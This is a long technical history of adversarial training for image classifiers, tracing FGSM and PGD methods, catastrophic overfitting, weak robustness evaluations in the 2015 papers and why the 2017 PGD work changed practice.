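Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations moved to the corners. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so corners alone are not the problem.

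They argue instead that the random start shortens the perturbation, which makes linearization more accurate. For an image with $d$ coordinates, its average squared $\ell_2$ length is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the step that Wong and colleagues recommend, this is $0.79\,d\varepsilon^2$. A plain FGSM step of about $0.89\varepsilon$, or 7/255, has the same length. With $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the formula gives $d\varepsilon^2$, the squared length of a plain FGSM step of $\varepsilon$, so this account also explains the failure at 16/255.

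Plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Both runs were stopped early if necessary. The random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy still collapsed to zero at 10/255.

### Gradient alignment and larger noise

To prevent the collapse at larger budgets, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign, which is 1 minus the gradient alignment. It keeps the gradient's direction steady and, unlike the penalty of Lyu and colleagues, does not depend on the gradient's size. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. But the penalty needs double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which cancels much of the time saved by taking one step.

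Training with two PGD steps also collapsed at large enough budgets, and training with one step did not always collapse. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs and the plain version did not, which is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results. There were too few ImageNet experiments to explain this.

Adding more noise is a remedy that takes less computation. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which draws its starting noise from a ball that can be larger than the budget, treats that noise as data augmentation instead of part of the attack, and does not clip the result back to the budget. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first compared the network's outputs at the two points instead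 of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. Then they removed the comparison and kept only the noise.

These methods are hard to reconcile with the claim that the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, because large noise without clipping also helps and can make the perturbation longer than an FGSM step. Noise may also keep the loss closer to linear near the training images, as GradAlign does directly.

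### Other proposed causes

Several later papers look for the cause of the collapse in particular training images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds real images whose loss falls after the one-step attack, as in the opening example. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevents it with little extra computation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to images that the network classifies with low confidence, and adjust each image's budget to the network's confidence in the correct label.

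*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger. This resembles the explanation of label leaking, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights.

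More than one of these accounts could be true. For example, a network that relies on the perturbation to identify the class needs shared features less, so the collapse could cause the network to forget them rather than result from the forgetting. A remedy's success is also weak evidence for the theory behind it, since GradAlign, extra noise and shorter steps all work on CIFAR-10 at moderate perturbation budgets. *SORA* (2026) sorts the remedies into randomization, regularization and adaptive step sizes.

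### One-step training in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods with the same network, schedule and data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
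| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

N-FGSM produces models almost as robust as GradAlign's in about a third of the training time. NuAT, which penalizes inconsistent predictions around each image, produced the most robust models of the one-step methods in this selection.

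Plain FGSM scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. If a run collapsed, that version came from before the collapse. Choosing versions this way also hides how often the methods collapse. The standard deviation is 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start and 0.41 for N-FGSM, which suggests that FGSM remains unreliable even with a random start.

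Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods do surpass plain PGD training, but that comparison is probably unfair because the benchmark is supposed to apply weight averaging, which smooths the weights over many updates, to every method, yet it lists PGD both with and without it. NuAT scores 0.4 points lower than PGD with weight averaging and takes 42% as long.

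Multi-step tests can also overestimate robustness, as the results for ELLE, another one-step method, show. Its accuracy averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With only three runs, a spread that large means at least one network had almost no robustness to AutoAttack, although it had looked fairly robust under 50-step PGD.

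## What did the 2015 tests measure, and what did they miss?

An attack can show that a network is fragile, but not that it is robust. If an attack fools the network on 30% of the images, accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations is at most 70%. None of the three papers of November 2015 tested its adversarially trained networks with an attack of more than one step, so their robustness figures are upper limits that a better attack may lower.

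| | Attacks on the network's own weights | Images made against another network | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | three one-step attacks | one shared set per experiment | – |
| Shaham and colleagues | FGSM with several step sizes | one stored set per data set | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | – | – | Gaussian, two strengths |

### Images borrowed from another network

The images that Shaham and colleagues stored had all fooled their ordinary network. Testing a retrained network on them measures whether it avoids the ordinary network's mistakes, but it can avoid those and still be just as easy to fool with other images.

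Two linear classifiers both correctly label the two-pixel image $(0.1, 0.1)$ as +1. One outputs the sign of the first pixel, and the other outputs the sign of the second. Lowering the first pixel by 0.2 makes only the first classifier wrong, so on the stored image $(-0.1, 0.1)$ the first scores 0% and the second 100%. Lowering the second pixel by 0.2 instead would reverse the scores.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much such a test can miss. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. They then perturbed the images with seven PGD steps, using three different networks to compute the gradients:

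| Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the PGD-trained network, % |
|---|---|
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0 |
| A separate copy with PGD training | 64.2 |
| The tested network itself | 50.0 |

Adversarial images generated against an undefended copy, like those Shaham and colleagues stored, exposed almost none of this network's weakness. The comparison isn't exact, because Mądry and colleagues perturbed every test image, while Shaham and colleagues kept only the images that had fooled their undefended network.

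### Random noise in place of an adversary

Lyu and colleagues tested their networks on images with added Gaussian noise, because a theoretical study had suggested a relationship between noise and adversarial examples. They never attacked the networks they had trained with their method. The table gives their test errors in percent for three maxout networks, each trained with and without the $p = 2$ adversary.

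| Network | No noise | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94 | 1.14 | 2.42 |
| The same, with adversary | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Convolutional maxout, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.76 | 20.17 |
| The same, with adversary | 0.39 | 0.44 | 14.36 |
| Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 13.08 | 13.37 | 16.88 |
| The same, with adversary | 12.28 | 12.81 | 16.80 |

On MNIST, adversarial training nearly halved the plain maxout network's error under the stronger noise. On CIFAR-10, it made no real difference to noise resistance. The stronger noise raised the adversarially trained network's error by 4.52 points and the ordinary network's by 3.80 points, eliminating nearly all of the adversarially trained network's lead on clean images.

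Even a large improvement under noise would be weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has a typical $\ell_2$ length of 0.28 on an MNIST image, but it spreads this length over 784 directions. It typically moves the image by only about 0.01 along any one direction, including the most damaging one.

Lyu and colleagues used this fact to explain why adversarial examples are rare in natural data. Suppose the label changes only if the image moves a distance $a$ in one particular direction, and the noise has a typical total length of $a$. For an image with $d$ pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{d}$ in that direction, so it must deviate by $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations to change the label. For MNIST, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, and a deviation that large will never happen by chance in practice.

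They checked the argument on softmax models, which are linear classifiers for several classes. For MNIST training images that a model classified correctly, they searched along the gradient of the loss for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class. With the weakest weight penalty, the average length was 0.274, with a standard deviation of 0.151.

They used these two numbers to predict the error under noise, treating the lengths as normally distributed and assuming that each image has a single dangerous direction. The prediction was good for noise of 0.1 (12.1%, compared with an actual 12.0%) but much too low for noise of 0.3 (25.5%, compared with 40.1%). They had warned that ignoring the other directions could cause an underestimate.

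They considered 0.01 the largest amount of noise that a person would not notice. Adding that much noise raised the model's error by only 0.07 percentage points, from 602 misclassified images in 10,000 to 609. They concluded that the claim that adversarial examples endanger machine-learning models was somewhat overcautious.

The conclusion is reasonable for a camera with a noisy sensor, but their own measurements suggest the opposite when an attacker chooses the perturbations. The noise had a typical length of 0.28, almost the same as the average perturbation that their gradient search needed to change an answer. Most of the lengths in their histogram fall toward the small end, so a gradient perturbation of 0.28 would probably change the answer for more than half of the correctly classified training images. Random noise of that length changed seven answers in 10,000.

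### An undefended network that looked robust

Huang and colleagues attacked each network using its own weights, so their tests are the most informative of the three sets. Their tests also produced a result that should have raised doubts about the attack. They introduced batch normalization for their hidden-layer variant, then added it to the other CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracies in percent under the loss-based attack with perturbations of $\ell_2$ length 0.5.

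| Training | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.0 | 74.7 |
| Dropout | 48.0 | 69.7 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 76.0 | 78.5 |

Adding batch normalization to an undefended network raised its accuracy under attack by nearly 33 points. This put it slightly ahead of the older adversarial training method without batch normalization, and only 1.3 points behind the new one. Huang and colleagues do not comment on this result.

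Batch normalization also changes how much the adversary seems to contribute. The adversarial method included dropout, so the dropout network is the fairest baseline. The adversary added 28 points to that network's accuracy without batch normalization and fewer than 9 with it. Dropout itself raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 6 points without batch normalization but lowered it by 5 points when batch normalization was used.

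It is much more likely that the attack works badly on networks with batch normalization than that batch normalization makes networks far more robust. This is an inference from later results for other networks. Strong multi-step attacks of this length generally leave ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with almost no accuracy, with or without batch normalization.

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues show how much a one-step attack can overstate the robustness of an undefended network. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the smaller of their two ordinarily trained ResNets classified 27.5% of images correctly under the one-step FGSM attack, but only 0.8% under the multi-step PGD attack.

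This budget was about three times that of Huang and colleagues, who cropped the images to 28 × 28 and scaled the pixel values to a range of about 1. The gap between one step and many could be smaller with smaller perturbations, so the ResNet results support the inference but don't prove it.

When gradients mislead an attack, adversarial images made using another network often do more damage than a direct attack. Here the normalized network scored 79.3% on the shared images and 74.7% under the direct attack, which is evidence against misleading gradients. But the shared images were also made in a single step, so both attacks may have been weak.

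The other two attacks have the same limitation because they also rely on slopes at the original image. The network scored 76.5% under the sign attack and 73.8% under the class-based one, but all three attacks fail if those slopes predict the network's behavior badly.

A flaw in the test program could also explain the result. During training, batch normalization standardizes each layer's values with averages from the current batch of images, but during testing it uses stored averages. If the program computed the attack in training mode and then measured accuracy in testing mode, it attacked a slightly different network from the one it tested. The paper does not say which mode the attack used.

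Huang and colleagues may have tuned the perturbation budget on their test images, which would make their method's scores slightly too high. They picked 10,000 images at random from each data set, and they call these a test set in one place and a validation set in others. They mention no separate images for tuning.

### 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues criticized the tests of Shaham and colleagues, pointing out that the paper reports 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, where such a score looks impossible. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an adversary who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey image. The network gives that image a single answer, which is right for only one class. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't exceed 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where all ten classes are equally common, or about 11% on MNIST, where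 the most common digit is 1.

A score of 70% under FGSM could be measured correctly and still be far above the worst-case accuracy. FGSM moves every pixel where the loss has a non-zero slope by exactly 0.7, so it can change a pixel of 0.2 to 0.9 or −0.5, but not to 0.5. A worst-case adversary can move a pixel by less than 0.7 wherever that does more damage.

The grey-image argument depends on the assumption that pixels range from 0 to 1. Shaham and colleagues mention this range only when describing the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, not for their own experiments. They also call their CIFAR-10 images "pre-processed" without explaining how.

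The assumption matters because researchers often standardize images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of MNIST pixels is about 0.31, so a step of 0.7 on standardized images changes brightness by about 0.22. An adversary with that budget cannot turn a digit into uniform grey. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was 89.3% accurate at a budget of 0.3, so a robust network could reach 70% at 0.22.

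For CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the same step would be a change of about 0.17. This is more than five times the 8/255 budget at which PGD lowered the 2017 network's accuracy to 45.8%. On either scale, 70% would be very hard to believe as a worst-case figure. Mądry and colleagues do not say which data set they mean.

The impossibility argument therefore depends on the scale of the pixels, which the 2015 paper does not give. The broader objection of Mądry and colleagues, that tests with FGSM alone are unreliable, doesn't depend on it. They did not re-test the 2015 networks, but their own FGSM-trained networks did very well against FGSM and failed completely against PGD.

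### How the standard of evidence rose

After 2015, researchers improved their tests mostly in response to defences that had passed weaker ones. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke one of these defences, defensive distillation, partly by replacing cross-entropy with the difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, taken before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

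The Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the difference in scores, helps when a network is extremely confident. If the correct score leads by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1 and that class's contribution to the cross-entropy gradient disappears, but the difference in scores still has a usable gradient. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the change did not strengthen the attack. The network's accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 45.8% under 20 ordinary PGD steps.

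PGD can also fail badly, as it did on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. When they tested the network with 100 PGD steps under an $\ell_2$ budget, PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, even with perturbations of length up to 4.5, three times the length that Huang and colleagues used. Perturbations of that size can turn one digit into another, so the apparent robustness was not credible.

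The likely cause was the network's first layer, which had learned to threshold the pixels. A unit that outputs zero until a pixel reaches 0.5 has no slope at 0.1, so it gives a gradient attack no information about how to change that pixel. Mądry and colleagues therefore tried the decision boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The network was much more fragile under this attack, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

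In the course notes *Robust Learning*, Wong (2022) describes the history of such defences as checkered, with many methods that did not work. In the best-known case, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

They usually adapted the attack to the defence. If a defence contained a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding the pixels, they kept the step in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

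Such adaptive attacks require skill, and researchers have little incentive to break their own defences. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does, and the fourth changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

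RobustBench, a public benchmark, uses AutoAttack to rank published networks under fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes defences that a standard attack can't test fairly, such as networks whose input gradients are zero almost everywhere or whose outputs are random. These rules help because even researchers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences often missed ones that worked.

Scores under these tests look low next to those of 2015. In Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison, PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported up to 78.5% under their loss-based attack. The norms, budgets and networks all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the older figure overstates robustness. Testing an undefended network is a better check on the attack itself. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the one tested by Rodríguez-Muñoz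 and colleagues to zero, even at a budget of 1/255.

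## Why did practice change in 2017 and not in 2015?

The min-max objective was essentially the same in both years, so it alone can't explain the change. The best-supported explanation is that Mądry and colleagues trained networks that kept much of their accuracy under many-step attacks. They wrote that they knew of no earlier networks this robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against such a broad set of attacks. The 2015 researchers' aims, tests and computers also explain parts of the delay.

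### What the 2017 paper says about earlier work

Mądry and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues with studying a version of the min-max problem, but list three differences from their own 2017 work. First, both earlier groups considered the inner maximization hard to solve, while in the 2017 experiments PGD often reached similar losses from different random starts. Second, the earlier groups took only one step instead of many. Third, Shaham and colleagues tested their networks only with FGSM, which can overstate robustness.

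Huang and colleagues called the inner problem difficult in general, and Shaham and colleagues called it intractable in general. Both statements are consistent with the 2017 result, because a simple search can do well on the networks people train even if the problem is intractable in the worst case. But neither group checked how much further a longer search would raise the loss.

The third point applies only to the paper by Shaham and colleagues, and even there it is slightly too strong, because their stored adversarial examples also included $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ steps. Huang and colleagues used three different attacks, though all of them took a single step.

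Mądry and colleagues cite neither Lyu and colleagues nor Nøkland in the June 2017 version of their paper or in the latest one. Yet they write that linearizing the inner problem leads to replacing every training example with its FGSM counterpart, which is what Nøkland did in October 2015.

The latest version adds older research, including the 2006 work of Globerson and Roweis, as well as a 2018 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, *Wild Patterns*. The survey's subtitle, *Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates the field to well before anyone reported adversarial examples for deep networks.

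### A theory for an existing method

The 2015 papers mostly justified what people were already doing. Shaham and colleagues set out to understand the success of adversarial training and conclude that their framework explains it. Huang and colleagues conclude that their formulation lets formally derived algorithms replace heuristic ones, but the algorithm they derived was nearly the same as the heuristic one. Someone who already trained on FGSM images could accept both papers and only change the norm or drop the clean half of the loss.

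Starting from the same theory, Mądry and colleagues reasoned that if training means minimizing the worst-case loss, a better attack should give better training. So they first studied how well projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner maximization problem, and then trained with it.

Shaham and colleagues came close to this argument. They cited robust optimization methods that solve a robust problem by repeatedly running a solver for the ordinary problem, and called these methods closely related to their own. But they judged it impractical to optimize fully at every iteration, so they took one step instead.

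This explanation is incomplete, because any reader in 2016 could have used ten steps instead of one. Kurakin and colleagues did so in November 2016 and reported no benefit.

### Clean accuracy or security

Much of the work in two of the three 2015 papers was aimed at accuracy on clean images. Shaham and colleagues' summary of their MNIST experiment lists better accuracy on the original test images first and resistance to new adversarial examples last. Lyu and colleagues tested only on clean and noisy images.

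Adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images only modestly. An earlier version of the preprint by Shaham and colleagues reported that the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations classified 91.36% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 0.57 points better than the ordinary network. In the last version, the gain is 0.16 points, which few people would consider worth doubling their training time.

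Mądry and colleagues begin with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, where someone may have a reason to attack the model. They accepted a loss of about eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in return for robustness. Anyone looking for a regularizer would have seen this loss as a failure and probably stopped.

Madry et al. also specified the attacker they wanted to resist, one who uses only gradients of the loss. They compared this to cryptography, which often assumes that an attacker can do only limited computation. They conjectured that no such attacker would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attackers. The conjecture may be false, but other researchers knew what they would have to do to refute it. None of the 2015 papers made a comparable claim.

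The difference in aims doesn't explain why the paper by Huang and colleagues didn't change practice either. They presented robustness as their main achievement and accepted a small loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016, researchers who cared about security had another defence, defensive distillation, that looked much stronger. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues posted it in November 2015, the same month as the min-max proposals, and published it at a leading security conference in 2016. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from about 95% to below 0.5%.

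The method changes how the softmax turns the scores $z_j$ into probabilities, by dividing them by a temperature $T$:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature $T$, then trains a second one at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when using the second network.

With two classes and a training temperature of 20, the correct label's score must lead the other by about 92 for the network to give it a probability of 99%. At a temperature of 1, 32-bit rounding starts to erase the gradient at a lead of about 17. A lead of 92 is far above that, so a gradient attack leaves the input unchanged.

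The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can recover a usable gradient by dividing the scores by 20 again or by using the Carlini–Wagner loss. Carlini and Wagner published two papers against the defence in July and August 2016.

Distillation probably drew attention away from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues name it first among earlier defences in their introduction, and mention the two min-max papers only later, in the technical discussion and related work. Distillation's reported attack success rate of below 0.5% was also more impressive than the 76.0% accuracy that Huang and colleagues reported under attack on CIFAR-10, although the two figures came from different attacks and data.

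The defeat of defensive distillation left room for another defence and made readers more suspicious of any that had passed only weak tests. The 2017 paper came out ten months after the second of the two attack papers, and its tests included the Carlini–Wagner loss, which did not exist in 2015.

This evidence is only about timing, so it doesn't show that anyone chose distillation over min-max training. Researchers were still working on adversarial training in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues scaled it up to ImageNet. But some did not read the 2015 papers as defences. Ororbia and colleagues, who responded to them in January 2016, treated adversarial training as a form of gradient regularization.

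### Tests that favored the weaker method

A one-step test can rank training methods in the wrong order. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and tested both with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained network scored 99.9% and the PGD-trained network scored 95.6%. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network scored zero and the PGD-trained network scored 93.2%. A researcher who tested only with FGSM would have chosen the FGSM-trained network and had no reason to train with more steps.

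The size of the budget also matters. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues say they trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, but present only the 8/255 results because the larger budget shows more clearly that the loss is not linear. They also report that FGSM training improved robustness to multi-step attacks when the budget was small, and in the latest version they still call FGSM a reasonable adversary to train against at small budgets. If the 2015 authors had run PGD at small budgets, they might have found little wrong with their one-step methods.

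Better attacks were already available in 2015. The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues was two years old, and DeepFool appeared in the same month as the min-max papers. Both were slower than one gradient step, but speed matters less in a test, which needs to run only once, than in training, which needs a new attack for every batch.

Weak tests can't be the whole explanation. Kurakin and colleagues tested with multi-step attacks in November 2016 and found that neither one-step nor multi-step training gave much protection against them. A careful reader could have concluded that adversarial training did not work against strong attacks. Seven months later, Mądry and colleagues showed that it could work. This is the strongest reason to think that their positive result changed practice more than their criticism of one-step methods did.

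### Networks and computing time

The 2015 networks were large enough, at least for MNIST. Shaham and colleagues used two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 200 units. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used the same numbers of filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. However, the smallest networks in their capacity experiments, which started with 2 and 4 filters, learned nothing useful from PGD examples.

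On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained both an ordinary ResNet and one ten times as wide with PGD:

| | Ordinary width | Ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, % | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD, % | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Average loss on perturbed training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

Widening the network cut the training loss to about a fiftieth but raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 points. Most of the improvement on test images was in clean accuracy. The narrower network's accuracy would have been striking by itself, so getting a striking result on CIFAR-10 did not require an unusually large network.

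Computing time was a more serious limit. One-step training needs two forward and backward passes per batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which need eight passes, and forty on MNIST, which need 41. Their method therefore took about four times as much computation per batch as one-step training on CIFAR-10 and about twenty times as much on MNIST.

Huang and colleagues say they lacked the time to train with their class-based perturbation. With ten classes, this would have taken more computation than training with seven-step PGD. Borrowed hardware does not distinguish the two groups, since Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a GPU machine belonging to another researcher, Mu Li, and Mądry and colleagues also thank a colleague for computing resources.

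The computation required for many steps remained a problem for larger images. An anonymous NeurIPS 2019 reviewer noted that one method made it possible to train a robust ImageNet model on a single workstation by computing the perturbation from the same backward pass that updates the weights.

Limited computing power can explain why nobody had a robust ImageNet model in 2015, but it is a poor explanation for MNIST. MNIST images are small enough that a group with one GPU could have run forty steps, at least for a single network. Kurakin and colleagues had 50 machines, and their multi-step training still failed.

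### A network that anyone could attack

Huang et al. and Shaham et al. released their code. Mądry et al. released trained networks as well as code, and publicly challenged other researchers to attack the networks. For MNIST, they trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. They published the trained weights of one and kept the other's secret, so the challenge also covered attackers who cannot compute the target's gradients.

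Releasing the weights lets everyone attack the same network. With only the code, an outsider has to retrain the network before attacking it, and if the attack succeeds, the authors can reply that the outsider trained it badly.

Two later papers by other researchers found that PGD overstates how well the MNIST network resists $\ell_2$ perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues report this in the latest version of their paper. The finding does not affect their main claim, which concerns $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

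The CIFAR-10 result held up better. In slides for a conference talk on broken defences, Carlini (2018) lists the training method among suggestions for anyone who wants a challenge, with the comment "We were not able to break it at all." He presumably meant that the attackers could not push accuracy well below the published figure, since PGD already fooled the network on more than half of the images. Carlini and his co-authors examined nine ICLR 2018 defences, and this method was one of only two that did not rely on missing or misleading gradients.

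The challenge probably did more to strengthen the paper's reputation than to create it, since the introduction and conclusion of the first version do not mention the challenge. A challenge also helps a defender only if the network withstands the attacks. If the 2015 networks were as fragile as the FGSM-trained ones of 2017, the first multi-step attack would have defeated them in a similar challenge.

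### How the result spread

The robust-optimization view spread within months. A workshop paper, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), extends it by giving the adversary a budget for the whole data set. In its simplest form, the perturbations must satisfy

$$\Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \|\delta_i\|^p \Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

With two images, $p = 2$ and a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move one image by 0.14 and leave the other alone. Perturbations that are each of length 0.1 or less also satisfy the condition, so this adversary is at least as strong as the usual one. Its budget is shared across images, similar to the one Xu and colleagues had used for support vector machines. The paper also includes one-step approximations similar to FGSM, so one-step methods had not disappeared.

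By 2018 the PGD-trained network was a standard point of comparison. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) claims that its method is more effective and more efficient than that of Mądry and colleagues. The method keeps weak attacks in training because, according to the paper, a network trained only on strong attacks can lose its resistance to weak ones.

ICLR accepted the paper by Mądry and colleagues as a poster, the ordinary format for accepted work, and did not select it for a talk. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers by influence, placed it second among papers from ICLR 2018. Such a ranking is a rough guide to attention and does not show why people cite a paper.

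### How much of the advance was new?

The advance of 2017 was arguably mainly empirical. The three differences that Mądry and colleagues list all concern how well they solved and tested the problem, not the objective. They took the multi-step attack from Kurakin and colleagues, as they acknowledge in the first version of their paper. Their argument for treating the perturbation as fixed includes a false corollary, and Huang and colleagues had given a more cautious version of the same argument two years earlier.

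Later work also made the extra steps look less essential. In a doctoral thesis, Wong (2020) reports that adding a random start before the step of FGSM, one of the earliest attacks, can be enough to train networks that resist much stronger attacks. This simple change brings one-step training within a few points of PGD training on CIFAR-10. The 2015 methods were therefore closer to success than their complete failure in the 2017 tests suggests. But some versions of the random start failed completely, and it took a multi-step test to show which ones worked.

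Wong's thesis also suggests that the 2017 method was important. Wong found that adversarial training overfits badly and that stopping it early matched virtually all the recent improvements to the algorithm, so three years of refinements had apparently added little to plain PGD training beyond what early stopping could give.

The 2015 papers had some influence. Huang and colleagues thank Goodfellow for discussions, so at least one leading researcher knew of their work. The gradient penalty of Lyu and colleagues belongs to a line of research that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues continued in 2024. It is harder to tell whether Madry and colleagues took their 2017 objective from the 2015 papers. They cite two of the three but trace the formulation to Wald.

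The 2017 advance can fairly be called empirical, but it was not small. Everyone who wrote down the min-max objective in 2015 could see that solving it would give robust networks, but only experiments could show whether it could be solved well enough.

### A different goal for the adversary

Researchers have since questioned the objective itself, partly because solving the inner problem well may not be enough. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* proves that training can fail to converge when the classifier and the adversary take turns playing their best response, even with a linear classifier and a simple model of the data. The classifier at the game's equilibrium is robust, but this kind of training may never reach it.

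Robey and colleagues object to having the adversary maximize cross-entropy. People train classifiers to minimize cross-entropy because they can't minimize the error rate directly by gradient descent, and a low enough cross-entropy guarantees a correct answer. Maximizing it is less sensible for the adversary, because a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

Suppose an adversary can choose between two perturbations of an image from the first of three classes. With one, the network assigns the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and with the other, 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first perturbation has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 compared with 0.80, so an adversary who maximizes that loss would choose it, even though only the second makes the network misclassify the image.

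The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues emphasize avoids this problem only when the worst loss is below 0.69, because the correct label then must have more than half of the probability. Their narrower CIFAR-10 network had an average loss of 1.11 on perturbed training images, so the guarantee could not have covered all of them.

Robey and colleagues let the adversary maximize the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's:

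$$\max_{j \ne y} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta).$$

If this maximum is positive, some allowed perturbation fools the network, and if it is negative, none does. The classifier still minimizes cross-entropy, which is a different objective from the attacker's, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without its decline late in training.

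Huang and colleagues had proposed a similar split in 2015. They argued that if the training loss is only a stand-in for the error rate, the adversary might as well try to raise the error rate directly. Their class-based perturbation does this by moving the input toward the wrong class that appears nearest.

The two rules are closely related when both use the same linear approximation. Let $m_j$ be the correct class's lead over class $j$, and let $d_j$ be the difference between their slopes. Huang and colleagues choose the class with the smallest $m_j / \|d_j\|_*$, which is the distance to that class. Robey and colleagues would then choose the class with the largest $\varepsilon\|d_j\|_* - m_j$. This quantity is positive exactly when the distance is less than $\varepsilon$, so both rules choose a class within that distance whenever one exists.

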